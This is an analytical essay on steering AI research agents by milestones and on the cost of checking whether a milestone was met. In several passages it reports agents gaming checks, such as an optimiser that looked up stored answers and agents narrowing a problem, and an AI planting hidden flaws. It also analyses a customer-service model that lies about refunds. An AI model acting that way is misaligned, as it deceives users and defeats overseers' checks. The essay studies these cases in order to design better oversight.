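# Does checking that a research milestone was met bring back detailed review of the work?

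## Steering research by milestones, and the objection that checking them brings back the reviewing

AI research agents are language models that run in a loop with tools to read papers, write code, run experiments and write up what they find, often for days without a person directing each step. Suppose a research director has a group of agents working on a method M for training a model with less data. After a week and three hundred experiments, the lead agent reports that M works. If it does, the director will put the next quarter's computing budget into M. Reading every experiment, at a quarter of an hour each, would take seventy-five hours, or about two working weeks, and by then the agents would have run six hundred more. So the director must either judge, without reading most of the work, whether the agents have reached the milestone "method M works", or stop the agents and read everything.

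Coarse steering means directing research by setting goals and milestones. The alternative is output review, in which a competent person reads and evaluates the individual papers, code and experiments. A milestone is a stated result that a research programme is meant to reach and on which a decision depends. Here the result is "method M works" and the decision is about the budget. The acceptance criterion is the condition that must hold for the milestone to count as met. "M works" does not have one yet. It would come much closer to having one if it were restated as "on questions the agents have never seen, a model trained with M on half the data scores at least as high as a model trained without M on all of it".

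Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University tried coarse steering on eight problems in electronic design automation, the software engineers use to design chips. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* sums up their approach as "Constrain the endpoint, not the route". They fixed what would count as a result, left the algorithm to the agents, and did not let whoever produced a candidate decide whether it had passed. On engineering tasks, they used separately prepared scoring code that the agents could not rewrite. One target was a 5% improvement in a complete placer, a program that decides where the components of a chip go. The agents produced theorems for restricted cases and a number of implementations, but a reviewer can tell from two scores, without reading the theorems, that the complete placer still missed the target on both benchmark suites.

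Other milestones are harder to judge, and how hard depends largely on the kind of task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, follows the researcher Jan Leike in placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are easy. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. The problem is the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways, which the paper calls hard to supervise.

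One piece of research can contain both kinds of milestone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a project in which agents built on its Claude models studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The score was the share a method recovered of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and for roughly $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents met the crisp milestone "recover 90% of the gap in this set-up", but the 97% does not settle whether they met the milestone "find a method that we can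 rely on in our own products".

### Why people want to steer this way

The simplest reason to steer research by milestones is that agents produce more than anyone can read. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a short statement of scope in several areas of optimisation and physical science, but no scientific ideas. The agents ran on subscriptions that cost $800 a month. In one run they wrote more notes in the first day than the two researchers could read in a week. After a few weeks there were 45 potential papers and 8 proposed laboratory programmes. At three working days for each of these 53 items, a full review would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months, while the runs continued to produce more. The three days are a guess, which Gusev and Bernal Neira think is more likely too low than too high.

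AI companies are in a similar position. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that individual decisions could carry higher stakes if automation speeds up AI progress, so the need for scrutiny may rise along with the amount of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he already barely looks at raw code. It also quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent, on the stage of automation the company is pushing towards, in which hundreds to thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

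People also want their corrections to keep affecting the work. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* (2026), a research agenda posted on an online forum, objects to having people only review work after it is done, because anyone whose whole job is to be the slow step is an obvious candidate for removal. On this view, people should spend their scarce attention on decisions that change the direction of the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira make a related distinction between keeping up and staying in control. They note that no chess player can follow a modern chess program, yet people still decide what chess programs are for. In a small example from the Fudan trials, the agents working on the placer proposed restrictions that made a theorem easy by abandoning the intended problem. The researchers rejected these restrictions, which kept the question intact without supplying any part of the answer.

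Reviewing can even hinder research. Zhu and colleagues selected 16 interventions in Fudan's logic-optimisation project for study, and 4 of them cut back review or procedure because audits and documentation had displaced the search for algorithms.

### The regress objection

All this assumes that the director can tell when the agents have reached a milestone. The regress objection is that telling requires the same reading that the milestone was there to replace. In steps:

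1. The director's decision rests on the milestone, so a false report of success leads to a bad decision.
2. A report of success is itself one of the agents' outputs.
3. The director cannot trust an output of the agents unless a competent person has read and evaluated the work behind it.
4. Therefore a competent person must read the work beneath the milestone before the director decides, and the milestone has saved nothing.

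Decisions do depend on milestones, and agents usually report their own success. Both are true of Swarm, the system that *Scientist World* (2026) describes. Its agents turn published papers into research environments and report their progress with a ranked set of labels, which Swarm uses to decide what happens next. The main target is a minimum experiment that runs the paper's method and supports its central claim. A lower label means that the method runs but the claim has no support yet. If an agent reports that it has finished before reaching the target, Swarm prompts it for more evidence. If the work still falls short, Swarm can stop the run or return to an earlier stage.

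There are also good reasons not to take such reports on trust. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent, says in the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Meiklejohn, in *the machine in the lab* (2026), reports two failures from a project on recognising songs in live recordings. In one, the agent's central claim failed on data held back for validation. In the other, the agent explicitly rejected a rule for cutting recordings into 90-second segments, then used that rule in its first implementation. Both came with clean code and persuasive charts. Meiklejohn, who has a PhD and years of research experience, had worked from the agents' reports because an AI researcher isn't autonomous if someone has to reconstruct every run by hand.

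These cases support the view that a director should not simply believe the report. But the objection holds only if reading the work is the only other way to check the claim, and there can be another good test even when the report is untrustworthy.

### An endless chain of checks, or merely an expensive one

People who raise the objection may mean either of two things, and the replies to them differ.

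In the strict regress, every check needs a further check. A person who reads the experiments can misread them, so somebody must check the reader, and so on. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, comes close to this when it treats human oversight as another stage of verification whose reliability someone has to establish. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this problem. Their agents built a pipeline that computes lower bounds for optimisation problems, together with evidence that a separate program can check, and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark models. A later audit, also by an agent, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, 188 of the old bounds passed, and a new campaign certified 203. Nobody showed any of the bounds to be false.

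Taken literally, the strict regress proves too much, because it would rule out output review as well as coarse steering: the careful reader would need a second careful reader. It is also a claim about every check, so a single check that is both easy and trustworthy refutes it. Suppose the milestone is to show that a certain 300-digit number is not prime, and the agents deliver two smaller whole numbers, both greater than one, that they say multiply to give it. If the director multiplies them and gets the original number, the agents have reached the milestone, however they found the factors and whatever else is wrong in their notes. The pair of factors is a certificate, an object delivered with a result that lets a simple procedure confirm the result without retracing how it was found. The director does have to trust multiplication, but that trust was in place long before the agents started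 and doesn't require another reviewer each time.

This reply doesn't answer a more modest version of the objection, which grants that a check exists but says it takes about as much skilled time as the review it replaces. That time includes both vetting the acceptance criterion and deciding whether it holds. Checking the factors of a number takes almost no time, because someone only has to multiply them. No single calculation can confirm that "method M works". Someone has to make sure that the agents never saw the test questions, that the model trained without M got a fair chance, and that the reported score came from the run the agents say it came from. Each of these checks may be quick, or each may require the director to go back into the code. Some people doubt that judging research is much easier than doing it; the forum post *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025) warns that the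 advantage might be small.

The cost version of the objection is about how much work checking takes, so it can be true of one milestone and false of another. The factors show that it is false of at least one milestone, but not whether it is false of "method M works". Requiring output review also doesn't guarantee that the review happens. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that people who must approve more than they can read will tend to approve it anyway, and that outsiders can't tell from a signature whether the work was reviewed.

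### The premise that carries the weight

Both versions of the objection assume that judging a result requires judging the work that produced it. The evidence needs to test this assumption, which is easy to confuse with the idea that judging a result requires knowing its source. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that people can check whether a result is correct, new and useful without knowing who or what produced it. That may well be right, but somebody would still have to go through a forty-page argument line by line. The director would save time if there were a way to judge the result without going through the argument, as there is for the factors but not for many other results.

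One of the Fudan trials can make the premise look either true or false. The agents claimed to have built a general optimiser for a type of reprogrammable chip, and it passed hundreds of checks that its circuits ran and did what they should. But the program was looking up good solutions in a store, using a code computed from the input. Another test of results exposed this by trying inputs that were not in the store. The earlier checks had established that the circuits worked, but the claim in doubt was that the optimiser was general. An objector will blame the failure on checking results without reading the work, but it seems fairer to say that the researchers had at first tested the wrong property. Someone still had to think of trying inputs from outside the store, and it is not obvious that a director who knew nothing of the work would have done so.

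The premise looks stronger where the research has no fixed end. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* distinguishes work towards a destination, where people can check whether they have arrived, from work in a direction, such as following up an odd result to see where it leads. For work in a direction, people have to judge the output and also the paths, including those the agents never took. A director can't tell from a score on the final product whether the agents explored the right things, because that is a question about the work itself.

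People can also accept a result without reading the work by relying on what they know about its source. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes judging a string theory textbook by following its claims from judging it by its peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most people who use such a textbook do some of each. It is an open question whether anyone can yet know enough about AI agents to rely on them in this way.

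The main positions differ over how far the premise holds and what to do where it does. Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without comprehension meaningless, and want independent auditors to question the people responsible for a piece of work to find out whether they understand it. Gusev and Bernal Neira would have each field use measured error rates and the stakes involved to decide which results to accept on machine checks, which on the judgement of agents, and which only after a person has understood them. Google DeepMind distinguishes mathematics and computer science, where a computer can do much of the validation, from most other sciences, where progress depends on how fast experiments can be run. Carlsmith is most hopeful about safety research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods. Bowkis and colleagues hold that a conclusion about whether an AI system is safe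 is hard to check even when every study supporting it is correct. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is about how to make AI systems trustworthy enough to be given work that people cannot check effectively at all.

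## Comparing the cost of checking a milestone with the cost of reviewing the work

The cost version of the regress objection is a claim about hours of work. If the agents have produced N outputs and a competent person needs r hours to read and evaluate each one, a full review takes N × r hours. For 500 outputs at an hour and a half each, that is 750 hours, or more than four months of full-time work for one person.

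The cost of checking a milestone has more parts. Someone has to vet the acceptance criterion, which means making sure that a result that satisfies it is the result the director needs. Call the time this takes F. It comes once for each criterion. Someone then has to apply the criterion to what the agents delivered, which takes V hours. Sometimes the answer is doubtful, and someone has to go back and read part of the work. If this happens with probability p and the reading takes R hours, it adds p × R hours on average. So:

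check cost = F + V + p × R

The milestone saves time if this sum is less than N × r.

### Three milestones counted in hours

The figures here are only illustrative, and the costs in a real programme could easily be several times higher or lower.

Suppose the milestone is a theorem, and the agents deliver a formal proof that a computer program can check. An expert spends 20 hours confirming that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and 2 hours running the program and confirming that it checked that statement. The total is 22 hours, about 3% of the time a full review would take.

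Suppose the milestone is a test score, as in the restated version of "method M works". Vetting the questions and the comparison between the two models takes 80 hours. Running both models and tracing the scores takes another 20, for a total of 100 hours, or 13% of a full review.

A broad conclusion takes much longer to check. Suppose the milestone is "the evidence as a whole favours M over its rivals", and that evidence is spread over 300 of the 500 outputs. If judging the conclusion requires reading all 300, the reading takes 450 hours and weighing the evidence takes another 100. The total is 550 hours, or 73% of the 750 hours needed to review all 500. The only real saving comes from skipping the 200 outputs that have no bearing on the conclusion.

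Doubtful results increase these totals only moderately. If the test score has a one-in-five chance of looking suspicious, and a suspicious score means reading 100 outputs, the average time rises by 30 hours to 130. Even if every suspicious score led to a full review, the check would save time on average unless more than 87% of scores looked suspicious.

The totals also grow differently. The table shows them for a case where the agents produce ten times as much work towards the same milestones and the conclusion still depends on three fifths of that work.

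| Milestone | Hours with 500 outputs | Hours with 5,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | 22 | 22 |
| Test score | 100 | 100 |
| Broad conclusion | 550 | at least 4,600 |
| Full review, for comparison | 750 | 7,500 |

Since agents keep getting faster, the most useful question about a milestone is whether the effort of checking it stays fixed, grows with the complexity of its statement, or grows with the amount of work behind it. Checking a test score takes roughly fixed effort. For a formal proof, the effort grows with the complexity of the theorem's statement. A theorem about whole numbers may take an hour to vet, while one that depends on forty new definitions requires an expert to read all forty, though still not the proof. The effort of checking the broad conclusion grows with the amount of work, so the regress objection, that checking a milestone brings back detailed review, is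 nearly right in that case.

A director can also spread F over several milestones. Testing four methods on the same questions takes 80 + 4 × 20 = 160 hours, against 3,000 for four full reviews, although a test becomes less trustworthy as agents repeatedly submit to it. V depends heavily on what the agents hand over. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that, of 24 working systems, 83% release their code but only 38% release the execution traces or random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. Without them, checking a score can require reconstructing the experiment.

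### A check that costs far less than the work

The clearest example of a cheap check comes from arithmetic. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the schoolbook method takes n³ steps, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition, because the product has n² entries and each entry takes n steps. Suppose the agents hand over three matrices A, B and C and say that C is the product of A and B. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this in 1977 without doing the multiplication again. Rao (2024) gives the steps in *Lecture 13*, a set of university course notes:

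1. Toss a coin n times to make a list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the answer.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the final lists from steps 2 and 3 differ, reject C. If they are the same, C passes this round.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only n² steps, and the check never multiplies one matrix by another. A correct C always passes, while a wrong C passes at most half the time.

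Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, d, in some row i and column j. C can pass only if D multiplied by r gives all zeros, so row i must give zero. Suppose the coin for column j is tossed last, when the other entries in row i already contribute some total s. If the last coin gives 0, the row total is s, and if it gives 1, the total is s + d. These totals differ, so at most one of them can be zero. The last coin therefore has at least an even chance of exposing the error, whatever the other coins gave.

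Each round of checking uses fresh coin tosses, so a wrong C passes k rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 2ᵏ. A round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes 10,000³, or a trillion, steps. A round of checking takes 3 × 10,000², or 300 million, and twenty rounds take 6 billion. Twenty rounds of checking therefore take about 1/167 as many steps as doing the work, and they pass a wrong answer less than once in a million times.

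This works only if the agents cannot predict the coin tosses. If they knew r in advance, they could deliver a wrong C whose errors cancel for that r. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the check to a matrix product from a language model, and fixes all three matrices before the checker draws r. Keeping the test questions for "method M works" unseen serves the same purpose.

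The director also has to accept a small chance of error. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (2026) proves that the number of steps in a check without randomness grows as fast with n as the number needed to compute the product. A randomized check still takes fewer steps than even the best possible method of computing the product, once the matrices are large enough. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an OpenAI proof from November 2026 puts the best method at about n^2.25 steps. Twenty rounds of randomized checking take 60 × n² steps.

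Checking a milestone saves no effort over reviewing the work when the work is small. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on handing a language model's computations to an outside machine, notes that multiplying an n-by-n matrix by a single list of numbers takes about n² steps, as does checking the answer by Freivalds' method. Similarly, when a director's agents have written only a two-page note, reading it may take no more effort than checking the milestone.

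### How often a pass is wrong

A check that takes little effort is still a poor choice if it passes too many false results. Suppose the agents report 100 discoveries, of which 40 are genuine, and the check passes 95% of the genuine ones and 10% of the false ones. It then passes 38 genuine discoveries and 6 false ones, so 86% of the discoveries that pass are genuine and 14% are false acceptances.

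The 86% depends on how many of the agents' claims are true, as well as on how accurate the check is. If only 10 of the 100 discoveries were genuine, the same check would pass, on average, 9.5 genuine ones and 9 false ones, so only about 51% of those that passed would be genuine. A director therefore needs a rough idea of how many of the agents' claims are true before deciding how much to trust a pass.

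A second check with the same error rates would raise the 86% to 98% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Freivalds' method guarantees this independence because each run uses new random bits. Research checks rarely have such a guarantee. If the test questions have leaked, a false result that passed the test once will pass it again. And if the agents may resubmit until they pass, each attempt gives a false result another chance to pass.

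Whether 86% is good enough depends on the decision. A director who wants a shortlist of ideas to follow up can accept 6 bad ones in 44. But if acting on a false result would waste the equivalent of 2,000 hours, a 6-in-44 chance of doing so wastes about 270 hours on average, which is more than the 100 hours for checking the test score. It could then be worth spending many more hours on the check. A full review has error rates too, so 750 hours of reading would not reduce the expected waste to zero.

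### Is evaluation easier than generation?

AI safety researchers have debated for years whether judging a piece of work takes less effort than producing it. Jan Leike argues that it usually does in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do alignment research (research into making AI systems act as people intend) while people evaluate it.

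In Leike's everyday examples, football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the jobs take. Leike also gives a formal example: computer scientists widely believe that P does not equal NP, which would mean that a large class of problems has solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

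The example closest to research is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take three hours each, or 12 hours. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate for so little effort, but two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. If every paper has a right verdict, one committee was wrong about each paper they disagreed on, so the committees were wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. The error rate could be higher, because both committees could have been wrong about papers they agreed on.

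Leike accepts that checking work is sometimes harder than doing it. For example, it is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Deliberate flaws are a more serious problem. An AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in the model's training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run before someone has reviewed it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. As a partial remedy, Leike (2023) suggests in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that another AI system point out possible flaws, since confirming a bug is much easier than finding it.

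John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that the argument from P and NP picks its examples unfairly. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument covers only cases selected for easy checking. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. Wentworth suspects that everyday examples have the same bias, because people mostly outsource work that they can check. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because a reviewer doesn't have to catch every mistake, and hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one could be fatal.

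A good reply to the example of the program is that a director who wants a program that stops can reject any program that does not obviously stop and ask for a clearer one. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high, and gets one that is barely over six inches, can ask for a taller pile instead of a better ruler. A milestone can also require the agents to deliver their result in a form that is easy to check. This helps most when the agents are merely careless. Agents trying to deceive the director could write a program that seems obviously to stop but doesn't, and Wentworth is mainly concerned with checks that must hold up against an adversary.

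Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, make a different objection, which applies even without an adversary. They argue that reviewing a 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the reasoning that the author developed while writing. On their account, checking takes more effort as the work gets longer and its reasoning gets deeper, since a mistake at one step can carry through to later ones. Checking whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. They conclude that delegation moves labour from production to inspection without removing it.

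Feng and Liu argue from how reviewing works and do not measure the hours it takes. Their argument also assumes that the reviewer must follow the reasoning, which isn't so for Freivalds' method or for FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores them. *Autonomous Research Agents* counts FunSearch among the clearest successes of AI research. But if the milestone is "this analysis is sound", the director has to judge the reasoning itself, and Feng and Liu's account seems about right.

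Leike's side is strongest on milestones with a test that someone can set in advance, such as a proof, a score or a faster program. Wentworth's objections matter most for milestones that must hold in every possible case, such as "this software has no security holes". Since an attacker needs only one hole, the checker has to rule out all of them.

Even where Leike is right that judging research is easier than doing it, a director may still have too much to read. Twelve hours is little compared with 1,000, but the agents do the writing, so the director doesn't save the difference. At 12 hours each, 500 papers would take 6,000 hours to review, which is far too slow even if judging research is a hundred times easier than doing it.

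### Controlling by results or by behaviour

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) distinguishes between controlling people by measuring what they produce and controlling them by watching how they behave. Coarse steering relies on measuring results, while output review is closer to watching behaviour because the reader follows how the agents reached each result.

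Ouchi studied a company's parts division in which 22 people, 3 of them managers, bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped the items had about 1,400 employees, including some 150 managers. Much of the difference is because moving items takes more people than ordering them, but the number of managers also reflects how each group worked. A buyer could ask three or four manufacturers for a price and compare the answers without studying their factories, while a warehouse foreman had to walk around and watch people work. The buyers also considered how honest and reliable each supplier had been.

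Ouchi argues that the right kind of control depends on whether managers can measure the result and whether they understand the process that produces it. Managers of a tin can factory understand the process so well that they can watch the machines and never look at a can. Nobody can write rules for choosing next season's dresses, but the owner of a fashion boutique can measure sales and markdowns. The Apollo moon programme could have used either method, since the steps were known and the capsule would either come back or not. It had hundreds of controllers watch every step anyway, because a single failure would have been too serious. So even a perfectly clear milestone can be a poor guide if the director doesn't learn that the agents missed it until the damage is done.

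*Organizational Control* (Ouchi and Maguire, 1975), an earlier study of employees at five levels of a hierarchy, found that the two kinds of control are not substitutes for each other. If that also holds for AI agents, a director who has good milestones may still need to look at some of the work.

Ouchi's last example, a corporate research laboratory, is a difficult case for coarse steering. Managers can't write rules that lead to discoveries, and they may have to wait ten, twenty or even fifty years to learn what a discovery was worth. Laboratories therefore hire people who already share their values, and reinforce those values through seminars, conferences and publication. Ouchi concludes that people who work together must either trust each other or monitor each other closely. A director would need some other reason to trust AI agents, since they have no long scientific training or place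 in a profession to serve as evidence. But a milestone doesn't have to cover a laboratory's whole purpose. A director who sets the milestone "Prove this theorem" is like the boutique's owner, who can't say how to get the result but can recognise it. The director would face the laboratory managers' problem if the milestone were "Find something that will matter in twenty years."

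## Writing a milestone so that someone can tell whether it was met

The time it takes to check a milestone depends heavily on what the director wrote down before the agents started. If the milestone is only "method M works", whoever checks it must go into the experiments just to find out what "works" could mean. The director can avoid much of this by settling six things in advance. For method M they might be:

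1. What the agents will deliver: models trained with M and without it, plus the scripts and random seeds needed to train them again.
2. The acceptance criterion: over five training runs each, the models trained with M on half the data score at least as high on average, on 2,000 unseen questions, as the models trained without M on all of it.
3. Who applies the criterion: an engineer from outside the project, who also keeps the questions.
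4. What the engineer must read: the questions, the training settings and the logs of the scoring runs, but not the three hundred experiments.
5. What counts as failure: a lower average score, a model that the engineer cannot retrain from the scripts, or no delivery by the end of the quarter.
6. What the director will do: put the next quarter's computing budget into M if it passes, and into its nearest rival if it fails.

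Starting from the last item is usually best, because the decision determines how strict the criterion has to be. The fourth item is an early test of the regress objection. If the only accurate entry is "everything the agents wrote", checking the milestone will bring back output review, and the director can find this out before spending money on the work.

The director should write all this down before seeing any results. Otherwise, if M falls one point short, the director may be tempted to decide that one point doesn't matter. Sometimes it doesn't, and the director can still change the criterion, but should record the change and the reason. Making the test hard to cheat takes separate work.

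### OpenAI's automated research intern

One of the best-known milestones in AI research shows what happens when some of these items are missing. In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Altman preferred such goals to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that he called the term AGI "hugely overloaded" and said OpenAI would build an automated researcher and define what that meant, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The new goal was narrower than AGI, but OpenAI had yet to define it.

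About six months before the deadline, an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, how the company would know it had reached the intern milestone. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki distinguishes an intern from a fully automated researcher by how long the system can work on its own and how specific its task has to be. An intern could try a particular idea for improving a model, but could not go off and solve alignment. Pachocki describes the kind of task an intern should handle, but does not set a success rate or a number of tasks.

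OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days.

Much of the evidence is about how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures are easy to collect because computers log them automatically, but they don't show that the agents satisfy the definition. Jungco (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 workdays is 24.8 hours of agent running time. A researcher who leaves four agents running for 6.2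 hours each reaches that total even if all four fail. The 3.1 figure is also easy to misread. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output.

Success rates are directly relevant to the definition, but they take more work to establish. For each task, someone has to decide whether it was a well-defined research task, how long a skilled researcher would have needed, whether the agent succeeded and how much help it had. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, which saves human time if people can trust its judgments. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

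The definition allows for human direction, so the interventions don't contradict it. But a count of interventions doesn't distinguish between directing an intern, such as telling an agent which dataset to use, and doing the intern's job, such as finding a bug that the agent couldn't find. The definition also includes tasks of a few days, while the longest tasks for which the text of OpenAI's announcement gives a figure take eight hours, or one working day.

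The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 45 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 15 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The success rate among the clear cases is 75%, but the true rate for all 100 could be between 45% and 85%. OpenAI may have had far fewer uncertain cases. But unclear outcomes are probably more common in research than in routine coding, so it would help to know how many OpenAI left out.

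Whether the agents are interns depends mostly on what "can carry out" means. They very probably qualify if it means that they sometimes complete such tasks with some help. The case is weaker if it means that a researcher can hand over a typical task and expect to get it back finished. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports newer figures, which OpenAI published in November. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. This is fast progress, but agents still needed help with, or failed at, 65% of the longer tasks.

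Averages like these also depend on which tasks researchers give agents. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers assigned equal numbers of the two, the average would be 52%. If they assigned four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% without the agents getting any better. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign, according to EconoTimes.

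OpenAI acknowledged many of these limits from the start. It called its measurements preliminary and said that overall progress would probably not keep pace with them. The September appendix explains that data on how much code researchers produce is easy to gather but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain. Success on researchers' tasks could be a more useful measure, but is complex to develop and validate. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) still lists lines of code changed among the outputs of research, alongside other measures.

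The company also published some of its methods. A discussion of *Research acceleration* on the forum LessWrong quotes one of them, a random sample of 2% of conversations from January to July. Staff wrote in the discussion that they wanted to make public disclosure the norm, because otherwise only a few companies would see how far AI was speeding up AI research. One employee asked readers which other measurements would be useful.

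Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) credits the company's caveats but objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade, and that nobody outside can check the work. The objection is fair from the public's point of view, but it matters less for a research director inside the company, who can open the records of any task. The September definition also fits what Pachocki said in the spring, so OpenAI is less likely to have invented it to suit the results. But a definition without a pass mark leaves a lot of room for judgement even if everyone is honest.

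Gear Live suggests watching whether OpenAI ships better models faster. That would be good evidence of whether research has sped up, but it is a different milestone, because a company could have excellent interns and still lack the computing power to use their ideas.

A stricter milestone could have used the same definition. For example, OpenAI could have promised in October 2025 to draw 200 tasks at random from those that researchers gave to agents in August 2026. Only tasks that two researchers had estimated at two to four days before the work began would be eligible. The agents would pass if they completed at least 60% of the sample with no help beyond the instructions and answers to their questions. Researchers from another team would judge each task and count unclear outcomes as failures. At an hour and a half per task, the judging would take 300 hours, which is a lot of time but far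 less than reviewing everything the agents did. With 200 tasks, chance could move the result by about seven percentage points either way, so a score of 62% would pass but not convincingly.

OpenAI would also have needed to say how its plans depended on whether it met the goal. In the September announcement, it didn't explain what it would have done differently if it had missed, so it is hard to say whether 60% would be too strict or too lenient.

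### Four ways to rewrite a vague milestone

Some aims are much harder to turn into a test than "build a research intern". Suppose a company's customer-service model sometimes tells users that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. The director asks a group of agents to "understand why the model deceives users". The agents can always supply an explanation, but nobody has said how good it must be. The director could rewrite the milestone in at least four ways. All the numbers here are invented.

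The first is to ask for a proof about a simplified version of the model's training. Suppose users give the model 1 point for announcing a refund, but 0 if they discover that it didn't issue one. They detect a false claim with probability q. Issuing a real refund takes extra steps, for which training deducts c points. A real refund then earns 1 − c, and a false claim earns 1 − q on average. If these are the only two options, a model that maximises its average points will lie whenever q is less than c.

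Anyone can check this proof in a minute, and a computer could check a much longer one once a person had vetted its formal statement. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, Pachocki gives a similar reason for OpenAI's use of mathematics to guide its work on reasoning models, which is that problems can be arbitrarily hard and still have a definite answer. The proof shows that this kind of training would reward lying, which is a reason to suspect the training. But it doesn't cover the actual model, which may lie for some other reason.

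A milestone can be a score measured on the actual model, but reaching the score doesn't require explaining the model's behavior. For example, the milestone could be to cut false refund claims from 8% of unseen conversations to below 1%, without reducing the number of real refunds the model issues. The company's payment records show whether each refund went through, so the checker only has to compare them with what the model told users. But the agents could meet this milestone by adding a filter that blocks the words "I have refunded you" until the payment clears. The company might be happy with the filter, but it still wouldn't know why the model lies, and the model might go on lying about delivery dates.

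The director can keep more of the "why" in a milestone by asking for a prediction. Suppose the agents think the model lies because the people who rate its answers can't see the payment records. Before anyone retrains the model, the agents predict that showing raters the records will bring false claims below 2%. If the model instead learned to lie from its original training text, showing raters the records should make less difference. The company then retrains the model and counts the false claims. The checker has to make sure the retraining followed the plan, but doesn't have to read how the agents arrived at their explanation.

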